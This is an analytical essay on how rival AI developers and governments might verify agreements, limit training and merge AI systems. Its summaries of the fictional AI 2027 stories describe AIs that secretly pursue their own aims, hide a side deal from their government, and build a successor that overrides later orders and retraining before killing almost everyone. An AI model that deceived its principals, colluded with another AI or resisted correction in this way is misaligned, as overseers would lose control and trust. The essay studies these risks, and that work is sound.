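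Forethought's AI auditor could limit these leaks by reporting only its conclusions. Both parties would need evidence that its hardware was running the agreed program, kept no data, and had no hidden way to send data out. To help the auditor notice fake records, Forethought proposes building prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one, and measuring how often they succeed. It expects the most useful versions of this technology to be difficult to build.

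### Checking chips, training and people

Rivals can agree on something easier to check than everything an AI will do, such as how much computing power each may use for training. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can judge intentions.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check how a developer had used its chips. The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would save copies of the model at different stages of training, along with the data used in between. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it led from one saved copy to the next.

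The inspector wouldn't have to repeat the whole run. If a developer has falsified 5% of the stretches in its record, an inspector who repeats 50 stretches chosen at random has a 92% chance of picking at least one falsified stretch. But this works only for chips the inspector knows about, so somebody also has to track where chips go after they leave the factory.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. They include security features built into AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. If the six were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all of them would miss it less than 2% of the time. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a determined government.

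Nuclear treaty inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed, but a developer can copy a model before deleting it. Verifying that a rival isn't training a more powerful AI is therefore easier than verifying that it has given up one it already has, which is a reason to reach agreements early.

### An AI that obeys can be told to cheat

Suppose B could inspect A's AI and find out exactly how it would behave. If the AI is corrigible, B would learn that it will do whatever A tells it to do next. FairBot could not prove that such an AI would cooperate, because that depends on an order A has not yet given. FairBot would defect, even if A's current intentions were peaceful.

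Wei Dai pointed out in 2018 and 2019 that an AI that lets its owner shut it down or change how it works can't easily make binding commitments to an AI that doesn't, or to one that answers to someone else. He thought the ability to cooperate would be important for competing, so corrigible AIs might lose out to AIs that could commit themselves. He expected some tension to remain even if an AI deferred to an idealised version of its principal. One commenter doubted that AIs would be especially good at keeping agreements, because software that can copy itself anywhere may be very hard to punish, while people have bodies and can't easily hide from the police.

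Rivals with corrigible AI are no worse placed to enforce agreements than governments are today. Governments have always been able to order their armies to break the treaties they sign, and have relied on inspection and the threat of retaliation to deter violations. Corrigible AI cannot provide the stronger guarantee of Tennenholtz's programs, that nobody can change the decision after the other side has read the program. That guarantee matters most when a single violation would decide the contest, because retaliation would then come too late.

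One partial remedy is to require both parties' consent for certain changes. A could give its AI any other orders, but could remove the rules that implement the treaty only if B agreed. The AI would then no longer be fully corrigible to A under Soares and colleagues' definition. If A discovered a dangerous flaw in those rules, B could refuse to let A fix it, or demand a concession in return.

A could keep the right to shut its AI down without asking B. This works well for promises of restraint, since an AI that is switched off can't launch an attack. It works less well for promises to do something, such as guard a shared facility, because A could break them by shutting the AI down. A could also train another AI without the treaty rules, so B would still have to keep track of A's chips.

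The agreement could also let A change the rules alone, but only after a delay and with notice to B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A is tempted to act because it can get 4 while B waits. If B learns of the order in time to act as well, A will get only 1, so A does better to keep the agreement and get 3. The delay would have to be longer than B needs to respond, and both sides would have to trust whatever device enforced it. The delay would also give A's leaders time to reconsider an order given in haste.

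The parties could instead leave their AIs fully corrigible and enforce the agreement with something simpler, such as a lock on the chips that opens only when both sides agree. This fits the argument, made in reply to Christiano's 2017 essay, that a person already bound by other means can safely delegate to a corrigible AI. A lock is easier to inspect than an AI, but it can enforce only simple rules. To enforce more complicated deals, the rivals might need to build an AI together.

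### A proposed limit on prediction

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. The natural logarithm of perplexity, 0.69 in this case, is the model's *pretraining loss*.

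Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. Developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence could be relative to people, though these could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They argued that without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter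 than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Even comparing two companies' scores takes some care. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.57, and the second model seems far past the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the companies.

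They were more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would appear to be far from the limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but a company could try subtler ones, such as training on data that worsens the score without making the model less useful. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It might sometimes be unclear what counted as cheating. For example, a company might have a good reason to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

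Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

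Larsen and colleagues think current models may already be good enough that further training of this kind could turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry that, while companies waited, researchers could keep inventing better training methods without using them. A company that later broke the agreement could then advance very quickly. As in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each side stands to gain more by acting alone as time passes, the agreement would become harder to keep the longer it lasted. They therefore want to limit the development of new methods too. They would still support the simpler proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because companies could improve a weak standard later.

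The proposal would help overseers less if their AI was already faithful. The limits would loosen as people got better at monitoring AI, even if they still didn't know what to do with it.

### Inspectors inside the companies

The companies have made more progress on admitting outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

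Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things such outsiders could track: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Evading all three measures together is harder than evading perplexity alone. For example, a company that secretly moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would still have to use computing power for the reinforcement learning.

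In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now has people at two of the leading rivals, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise, without revealing the other's secrets.

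For now, though, the assessors are there at the companies' invitation, and neither arrangement enforces a treaty between the companies. An inspector can report a violation but can't make a rival stop. Two governments would need inspectors whom both trusted and neither could send home as soon as they found a violation. The governments would also have to let these inspectors into military projects, where the reasons for secrecy are strongest.

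## Merging rival AI systems into one

Rivals need inspectors as long as each has an AI that could break their agreement. If they replaced their AIs with a single one that served them all, they would have no rival system left to inspect.

### Trade or merge

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. The companies can trade, but then they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but somebody has to monitor the managers for as long as the company exists, because managers have interests of their own.

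Two AIs might avoid that last problem by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign a payoff to each outcome. They would then give it all their information and physical assets. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI would pursue the agreed average. Wei Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Both builders can watch the new system from the start, so neither has to rely on code shown to it by the other, which could be fake.

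After the handover, the old AIs have nothing left to fight with, so the agreement needs no further enforcement. Fearon's two gunslingers would be in the same position if they both gave their guns to a sheriff they had chosen together.

Wei Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. In 2019 he added that AIs would probably coordinate far more easily than people do. Robin Hanson found this implausible, and pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Wei Dai answered that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that they will look for minds that cooperate well because cooperation is such an advantage. He may be right in the long run, but the first few overseers with powerful AI might not have such minds available.

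When the AIs are faithful, the principals decide whether to merge them. Merging appeals to the principals because it would end the race. None of them would still have a separate AI with which to act first.

### Getting the intended mixture

*Values handshakes*, an entry on such mergers, quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. Both agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they merge into an AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Compared with dividing the territory, merging lets them use each resource for whichever product it suits better and present a united front to any newcomer.

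However, maximizing a weighted average of two goals won't necessarily produce a mix. Suppose each of 100 units of matter can become either a paperclip, worth 0.6, or a thumbtack, worth 0.4. Making 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks scores 52, but making 100 paperclips scores 60, so the merged AI makes no thumbtacks. One commenter on the 2019 post warned that a merged AI might similarly ignore whichever goal was harder to achieve. Adjusting the weights beforehand might not help, because chance events could determine which goal that was.

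The problem disappears if each side values each extra unit less than the one before. If each side values its product logarithmically, the highest score comes from exactly 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. Principals who value every unit equally would have to write the shares into the agreement instead of relying on the weights.

### Owners with different beliefs

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied a machine that two parties, perhaps two nations, build to act for both of them. He asked what the machine must do for its policy to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

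If the parties have the same beliefs, the machine can maximise a weighted sum of their expected payoffs, with weights that never change. If their beliefs differ, it has to do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If A and B start with weights *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ, and gave an observation probabilities *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ, A's new weight is

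*w*ᴬ*p*ᴬ / (*w*ᴬ*p*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ*p*ᴮ)

Suppose A and B start with equal weights of 0.5. A assigns an 80% chance to a new kind of fusion reactor working, and B assigns 20%. The reactor works. Multiplying A's weight by 0.8 gives 0.4, and multiplying B's by 0.2 gives 0.1. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A second observation like this would raise A's weight to 0.94. Small disagreements also add up. Ten observations to which A assigned 55% and B assigned 45% would raise A's weight from 0.5 to 0.88.

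Both parties accept this in advance because each expects to win. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing. Critch proved that with fixed weights, at least one of them would expect less than 27.

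In 2008, Wei Dai proposed averaging the two sides' beliefs and, separately, their goals. With equal weights, the robot would cut the cake in half. He later suspected that Critch's result might not apply to AIs that used a different decision theory, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

I find this result troubling when principals haven't yet worked out what they want. Being right about fusion reactors doesn't make A's ideas about the long-run future any better, but A now has four times as much say in it as B. By the time B has finished reflecting, B's conclusions may hardly count. The parties could set a minimum for each weight, though they would lose some of the expected gains from betting.

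The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Critch notes that a machine that serves only A is also Pareto optimal. He assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and have finished updating on them, and he leaves for future work how to get them to report their beliefs and aims honestly.

### Consensus-1

The best-known description of a merged AI is in *AI 2027*, a fictional story that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote to explore a forecast by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It has two endings, neither intended as a recommendation. In both, American and Chinese AIs end an arms race by jointly designing a successor called Consensus-1.

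In one ending, Consensus-1 is supposed to want both countries to flourish. But the AIs that design it secretly pursue their own aims. It inherits a compromise between those aims, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, only the Chinese AI is disloyal. The two AIs secretly divide up space, giving most of it to the American side, and design Consensus-1 to enforce both this bargain and a public treaty. That duty overrides any later orders or retraining. The American AI reports everything to the White House. The Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Two years later, the Chinese government falls in an AI-assisted coup.

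Faithful AIs would not betray their principals like this, but the principals would still face a dangerous handover. If A gave up its old AI first, B could keep its own and attack. In the story, both countries gradually replace their chips, at the same pace, with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this requires no trust, because a country that broke the deal halfway through would have to fight both its rival and the new chips on its own territory. The table uses invented numbers to show how this would work if each side started with 100 units of strength.

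| Share of chips replaced | Cheater's strength | Strength opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 110 |
| 30% | 70 | 130 |
| 50% | 50 | 150 |

Hidden data centres matter less than they would under an ordinary treaty, because most of the cheater's own infrastructure would be helping to find them. The early stages are riskier if one side is stronger. If A started with 130 units and B with 100, A would be stronger than everything opposing it until it had replaced about 12% of its chips. The argument also depends on the new chips being able to respond before a surprise attack decides the outcome.

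The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later story with a different plot, depicts a more painful handover. Making enough of the new chips takes almost a year. For the first few months, governments can enforce the deal only by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Consensus-1 then enforces a deal among three AIs, two of them disloyal to humanity, and people permanently lose three quarters of space. Even Consensus-1's designers are not entirely confident that it has the goals they meant to give it.

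### Whether rivals could build it

Modern AI systems are trained, and may contain no utility function that anyone could extract and average. Wei Dai replied to this objection in 2019 that AIs might be able to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and that if they couldn't, they could negotiate a compromise and build a successor to pursue it. He also thought that AIs with simple values would find merging easier, which he considered bad news.

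The same is probably true of principals. A government that wants only territory can state that aim in a sentence, but one that is still weighing freedom against welfare has no finished aim to contribute, and governments are even less likely than neural networks to contain a utility function. Governments that are still undecided would have to write a treaty and train the new AI to uphold it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect merging rival AIs to be easy for anyone who has solved alignment for superintelligence, since a treaty is just another set of rules for an AI to follow. But overseers might have corrigible AI without solving that problem. Herd argued for instruction-following AI on the grounds that developers wouldn't need to specify lasting goals precisely and could fix their mistakes later. If a merged AI ignored later orders, its builders would have to get its goals right the first time.

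In *AI 2027*, some executives consider secretly training AIs to be loyal to them, and either rival in a joint project might try something similar. The side with the better AI would be better at both hiding such a loyalty and finding one. A system may be easier to inspect during construction than after it is finished, but inspection is still hard if nobody fully understands what training produces.

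Even a perfectly built compromise would reflect the balance of power before the merger. If the weights depend on who would have won a war, each side has a reason to keep arming until the talks end, as it does under Nash's rule. People without powerful AI may get no weight at all. One commenter compared them to the peoples colonised by European empires, which fought one another constantly but still divided much of the world among themselves.

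Hanson hoped that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect people. Wei Dai pointed out that AIs that could merge wouldn't need such laws. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (Millidge, 2025) argues that cooperative values develop when many agents have roughly equal power and can band together against anyone who cheats. A merged AI with no rivals would face no such check, so the protection of outsiders would depend entirely on what its builders had put into it.

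### Who could still correct it

Before a merger, each of the two principals, A and B, can redirect or shut down its own AI. If A alone had that power over the merged AI, B would have surrendered everything to A. The simplest solution is to give the power to nobody, as in Consensus-1. That makes the deal binding, but it also makes the merger irreversible, so the principals could reflect for as long as they liked afterwards but couldn't act on their conclusions.

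They could instead make the merged AI corrigible to all of them together, so that it accepted new instructions only when every principal agreed. This would protect each principal if the others changed their minds, but it might also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the system has a flaw, and each principal independently has a 70% chance of recognising it. The chance that all of them recognise it is 49% with two principals and only 17% with five. Even if they all recognised it, a principal who benefited from the flaw might refuse to fix it. Majority voting would make corrections easier, but two principals out of three could then vote to take the third one's share.

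Stopping the system could require less agreement than redirecting it. If either of two principals could pause it, the chance that one of them would stop the flawed system would rise to 91%. Each could also threaten a pause to extract concessions, so the agreement would have to limit how long one principal could pause the system alone. Some functions, such as defence against outsiders, might have to keep running during a pause.

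The principals could also make a narrower compromise. The merged AI could keep the peace and hold each principal's share of influence in a flexible form until that principal decided how to use it. A could then change its mind about its own share without asking B, and only the rules that protected them from each other would need joint consent. This gives up some of the efficiency of a full merger, in which one AI uses every resource wherever it does the most good, but I think that loss is worth accepting for principals who don't yet know what they want.

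Joint correction works only if the principals can judge the system for themselves. If it becomes their sole adviser, they will depend on it to tell them whether it needs correcting. Each principal could keep a smaller AI for a second opinion, but the others would then have to check that it stayed small. This would bring back some of the monitoring that the merger was supposed to eliminate.

The forecasters behind Consensus-1 have since published a plan they do endorse. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would spend the years until then solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and "keeping the whole thing reversible". An AI that put its original treaty above every later order would not meet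 that last condition.

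## Whether alignment research needs coordination and wisdom research beside it

Safer bargaining, inspection and mergers would all take years of research. Many of the people who could do it are still working on how to make AI faithful. Since at least 2018, alignment researchers have argued about whether some of them should switch to this research, or whether faithful AI could do it once it exists.

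### Where the next researcher should go

Christiano has always put alignment first, but he came to give the other problems more weight. In 2018 he told Wei Dai that protecting people's values from AI and getting AI to help them with moral questions were significantly lower priorities.

In a 2021 comment on Christiano's essay on decoupling, Wei Dai wrote that in a sane civilisation "tons of people" would already be studying how to define manipulation, how to enforce agreements against it, and how to spread good habits of reasoning. He thought almost nobody was. Christiano replied that he considered the value people would lose through bad deliberation about as important as alignment. He guessed that the problem received between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment alignment did, and thought this made a strong initial case for working on it. He was still more optimistic than Wei Dai about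 how deliberation would go.

Critch wanted the next researcher to work on bargaining. He argued that companies will pay for alignment research anyway, because they already have a strong incentive to make AI do what they want, but he saw no such incentive to work out how rival companies and countries could govern one another. He recommended studying how multiple AI agents learn together, how groups can make fair collective choices, and how rivals can see what each other's systems are doing. His advice was meant for people who would otherwise make AI more capable, and he did not want Christiano to quit alignment. He said he would reconsider if the largest technology companies stopped trying to control their systems.

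Christiano answered that in Critch's own production web story, those companies try to control their systems and fail. If that happens, an extra alignment researcher could matter a great deal. He also expected faithful AIs to have much the same trouble cooperating as people do, so he would rather help existing institutions cooperate than study cooperation between artificial agents.

Some of the disagreement comes from different guesses about the size of each danger. All the figures below are personal estimates.

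| Who and when | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Christiano, 2021** | Bad deliberation will lose about 10% of the future's value through avoidable failures, and another 10% through harder ones |
| **Wei Dai, 2021** | Bad deliberation will lose a very large share, easily more than 50% |
| **Critch, 2021** | At least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between cultures causes extinction this century, and at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single power |
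| **Critch, 2024** | A 35% chance of extinction after people lose control of an early AGI, and a further 50% from gradually ceding the economy to AI |

Critch gave the last pair of estimates in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024). Together they imply that humanity has a 15% chance of survival. If alignment research removed the early danger and the later one stayed as likely as before, that chance would rise only to 23%. Removing the later danger instead would raise it to 65%. Anyone who believed these numbers would have good reason to follow Critch's advice, unless the later danger was much harder to reduce than the early one.

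The 50% depends heavily, though, on Critch's assumption that between 1% and 10% of people will accept the replacement of humanity by machines and grow more powerful as the economy stops serving people. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. Making AI obedient doesn't help against people who order it to help replace humanity. More time to reflect might not help much either, so this problem is somewhat different from a race that everyone would regret. Critch responded by founding a healthcare company, because he wants industries that serve people to stay strong enough to defend them.

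### Leaving cooperation to faithful AI

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied to Critch in 2021 that people could solve alignment first and then use the aligned AI to design cooperative AI. Kosoy added that uncooperative AIs would have a reason to change themselves, even if they saw only a small chance that their rivals would do the same.

The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between waiting and acting shows why. Two AIs that always act get 1 each. Suppose one changes itself so that it waits whenever it can confirm that the other will wait too. It still gets 1 against a rival that always acts, but gets 3 against one that has made the same change. If there is a 5% chance of meeting such a rival, the change raises its average payoff by 0.1, so it is worth making unless making it reduces the payoff by more than that.

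Opening the AI to inspection might well do more harm, for example by revealing secrets that help the rival win. Its principal would also have to give up the power to order it to cheat. A faithful AI can recommend this but can't make the decision. Kosoy called the claim plausible and asked for more research.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. Shulman agreed with Kosoy that smart, faithful systems could do the technical work on cooperation, but he thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. The companies that argued in November 2026 over how to limit training already faced one of these problems, and they could not wait for a superhuman negotiator to solve it. Some early choices are also irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

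AI may also learn to help with some problems much sooner than others. Christiano wrote in 2018 that, compared with people, AI might be especially good at tasks with rapid feedback. Designing agents that cooperate is partly such a task, because researchers can run millions of simulated negotiations and compare the results, but working out what a country should want doesn't provide rapid feedback. Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, argues that AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so if nobody intervenes, it will start improving itself rapidly before it has answered the philosophical questions that matter. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai, discusses whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

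Kosoy's reply therefore answers Critch's call for technical research better than it answers Wei Dai's worry about deliberation. Wei Dai hoped in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) that future AI advisers might recognise problems that today's leaders ignore. But the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he thinks too few people are working on making AI good at it.

### Whether principals would ask for help

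Even a wise AI can help its principal only if the principal lets it. One commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argued that every major power would have superhuman advice, and that an AI that failed to warn its principal of a foreseeable disaster would have an obvious design flaw. In a later debate about corrigibility, one participant hoped that AI would persuade its principal to avoid an arms race, and another answered that the principal could tell a corrigible AI to stop persuading.

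Leaders could already ask people for this kind of help. A commenter on Dickens's essay pointed out that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers and social scientists to work on such problems, but none had. People can also ignore good advice when they have it. Dickens observes that factory farming continues even though moral philosophers nearly agree that it is wrong.

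On the other hand, a warning from a superhuman adviser might persuade a leader more than one from a philosopher, especially if it concerned the leader's own survival, as in Shulman's argument about the great powers. Herd ended up relying on a similar idea after none of his readers' suggestions in August 2024 seemed workable to him. He hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI would grasp the danger at once, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use their AI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

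In that plan, a few politicians determine the outcome with a tool that alignment researchers supply. Herd thought researchers could probably get AI to follow its user's intentions, but he said he was no longer sure he wanted to keep helping until he understood the consequences. He also asked what people could do in advance to make a sensible reaction more likely. That is a question for research on coordination, and it can't be left for AI to answer because the preparation has to happen before the AI arrives.

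### When better alignment makes things worse

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work has made catastrophe more likely. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. It made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, which helped make it popular, and ChatGPT's success set off a race for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

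Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because customers want AI that behaves well, so companies pay for it. But no customer pays a company to keep dangerous technology from spreading. He thinks even perfect alignment would leave several organisations with powerful AI and conflicting intentions, which "seems like a recipe for disaster" without far better governance. He therefore asks researchers whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions elsewhere. He admits he doesn't know how to make the alternative succeed, and hopes he is wrong about alignment.

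There is some tension in his argument, because if companies would pay for alignment research anyway, one researcher joining or quitting doesn't change the speed of the race much. His criticism applies best to work that companies would not otherwise have done, or would have done only years later, but it is hard to tell which work that is.

Partial progress can do harm by making an AI safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this a "dangerous valley", and David Krueger calls it the "ditch of danger" in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. In an invented example, a developer gains 10 by releasing an AI and loses 20 if it causes an accident, while society as a whole gains 20 from the release and loses 200 in an accident.

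| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain from release | What the developer does | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | Waits | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | Releases | −40 |
| 5% | 9 | Releases | 10 |

Cutting the risk from 60% to 30% makes society worse off, because the developer then releases the system. Reducing the risk further makes release worthwhile for everyone. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments license risky releases and make developers protect their models from theft, so that one reckless developer can't act for everyone. They also warn that alignment work can speed up capabilities, give people false confidence, or help a malicious principal. But they expect that institutions can limit all of these problems, and conclude that supporting alignment is still very beneficial.

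Their analysis deliberately leaves out risks from the competitive environment in which people use AI, although they expect much of it to apply there too. A faithful AI would almost eliminate the chance of an accident and so get its developer across the valley, but it would not stop two principals from starting a war. Better alignment could even make war more likely if fear of accidents had been holding them back, as in the model of two states racing towards superintelligence.

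*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Dai argues that they are unlikely to release an AI while they can see such a problem, but may release it despite problems they can't understand. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concludes that solving legible problems has little value and may do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

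One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for problems they understood. The Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will release AI despite its known faults, fixing those faults does less to hasten the release, which weakens Wei Dai's argument against ordinary alignment work. His case for making obscure problems legible would also be weaker, because leaders might ignore those problems even once they understood them.

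Wei Dai also considered that Christiano might reply that researchers may have to solve an easy, visible problem, such as aligning today's models, to learn how to solve a harder one, such as aligning AI that people can no longer check. Another commenter suggested that people could leave most of the philosophical problems until they had built a corrigible AGI. That might be right for a single cautious principal, but a race would make it much harder to postpone those problems.

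### Building AI with good values instead

Another response to rash principals is to build AI that doesn't depend on their judgment. As one critic of corrigibility put it, an obedient AI's behaviour won't be "any wiser or more moral than the principal". But a value-aligned AI could refuse to start a war that its owner ordered in a hurry.

Dickens writes that almost nobody is working on AI that would solve ethics and then behave ethically. Alignment researchers mostly want AI to do what people want. A commenter suggested that Ilya Sutskever, who runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, was an exception because he had said he wanted AI to care about all sentient life. Dickens wasn't convinced that Sutskever was actually working on this.

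Training is part of the difficulty, because nobody has examples of a perfectly just society to train on, whereas a company can easily collect well-written poems. Dickens adds that experts can tell Kant's philosophy from an undergraduate's but may not be able to say whether Kant's or Hume's is better, and the AI would have to do better than both.

It may also be hard to keep an AI value-aligned. One of Herd's readers noted that anyone with an open model's weights can cheaply turn it into one that only follows orders. Nielsen expects armies and intelligence agencies to build versions with fewer scruples. A government that feared its rival would be especially reluctant to use an AI that might refuse to fight.

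Value-aligned AI would prevent the race only if the rival systems agreed about what was good. If two governments each built an AI that pursued that government's idea of the good, the AIs would still compete, and neither government could stop its own. Each government would also have to settle on its values before building its AI, making the hasty decision that reflection was meant to prevent.

A compromise could avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models already tries to balance deference with ethical judgement, and an AI that mostly defers could still refuse a short list of disastrous orders. Herd would use intent-aligned AI first to enforce his moratorium and then to solve value alignment. His plan would allow time for reflection only if the moratorium held, so it depends on political coordination as much as the other plans do.

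### Who is doing this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates how many people work full-time, or the equivalent, on AI safety.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical work** | 300 | 600 |
| **Other work, such as governance** | 100 | 500 |

Non-technical work grew from a quarter of the total to almost half, so people who want more attention to politics have got some of it. Probably few of the 500 study what would happen among rivals whose AI was already faithful, or how people could deliberate better, though the count doesn't show how many do. Dickens wrote in November 2025 that, to his knowledge, nobody worked full-time on steering superintelligence towards solving philosophy.

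Alignment research and work on better deliberation both get far less investment than research to make AI more capable. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that capabilities research gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. If Christiano's guess from 2021 still holds, better deliberation gets between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much as capabilities.

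Several kinds of funder support the existing work. AI companies pay for some of it, including Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors work inside the company. ARIA, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk support research on bargaining and coordination. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Critch volunteers, also gives grants to businesses, and he wants more of these grants to go to industries that serve people. In late 2025 Dickens complained that companies were ignoring almost every problem except alignment. Companies have since proposed limits and pauses, which makes his complaint less true of coordination but no less true of deliberation.

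A field this small may be a good place for one more person. Suppose each doubling of effort brings the same progress in either field. A newcomer then adds about 100 times as much to a field with a hundredth as many people as alignment. If the two problems are equally important, the newcomer would achieve more in the smaller field unless a doubling of effort there brings less than a hundredth of the progress it brings in alignment.

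Dickens thinks progress there may be about that slow. He writes that some comparable questions in philosophy have seen depressingly little progress in 300 years, and he doesn't expect much in the next ten. There are several such problems, and failing at any one could be catastrophic. He would rather pause AI development, but he doubts a pause is achievable and isn't sure people would use the time well.

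His pessimism is more convincing about moral philosophy than about coordination. Researchers can't easily tell how close they are to knowing what humanity should want, but they can hide an illegal training run in a test data centre and see whether an inspector finds it.
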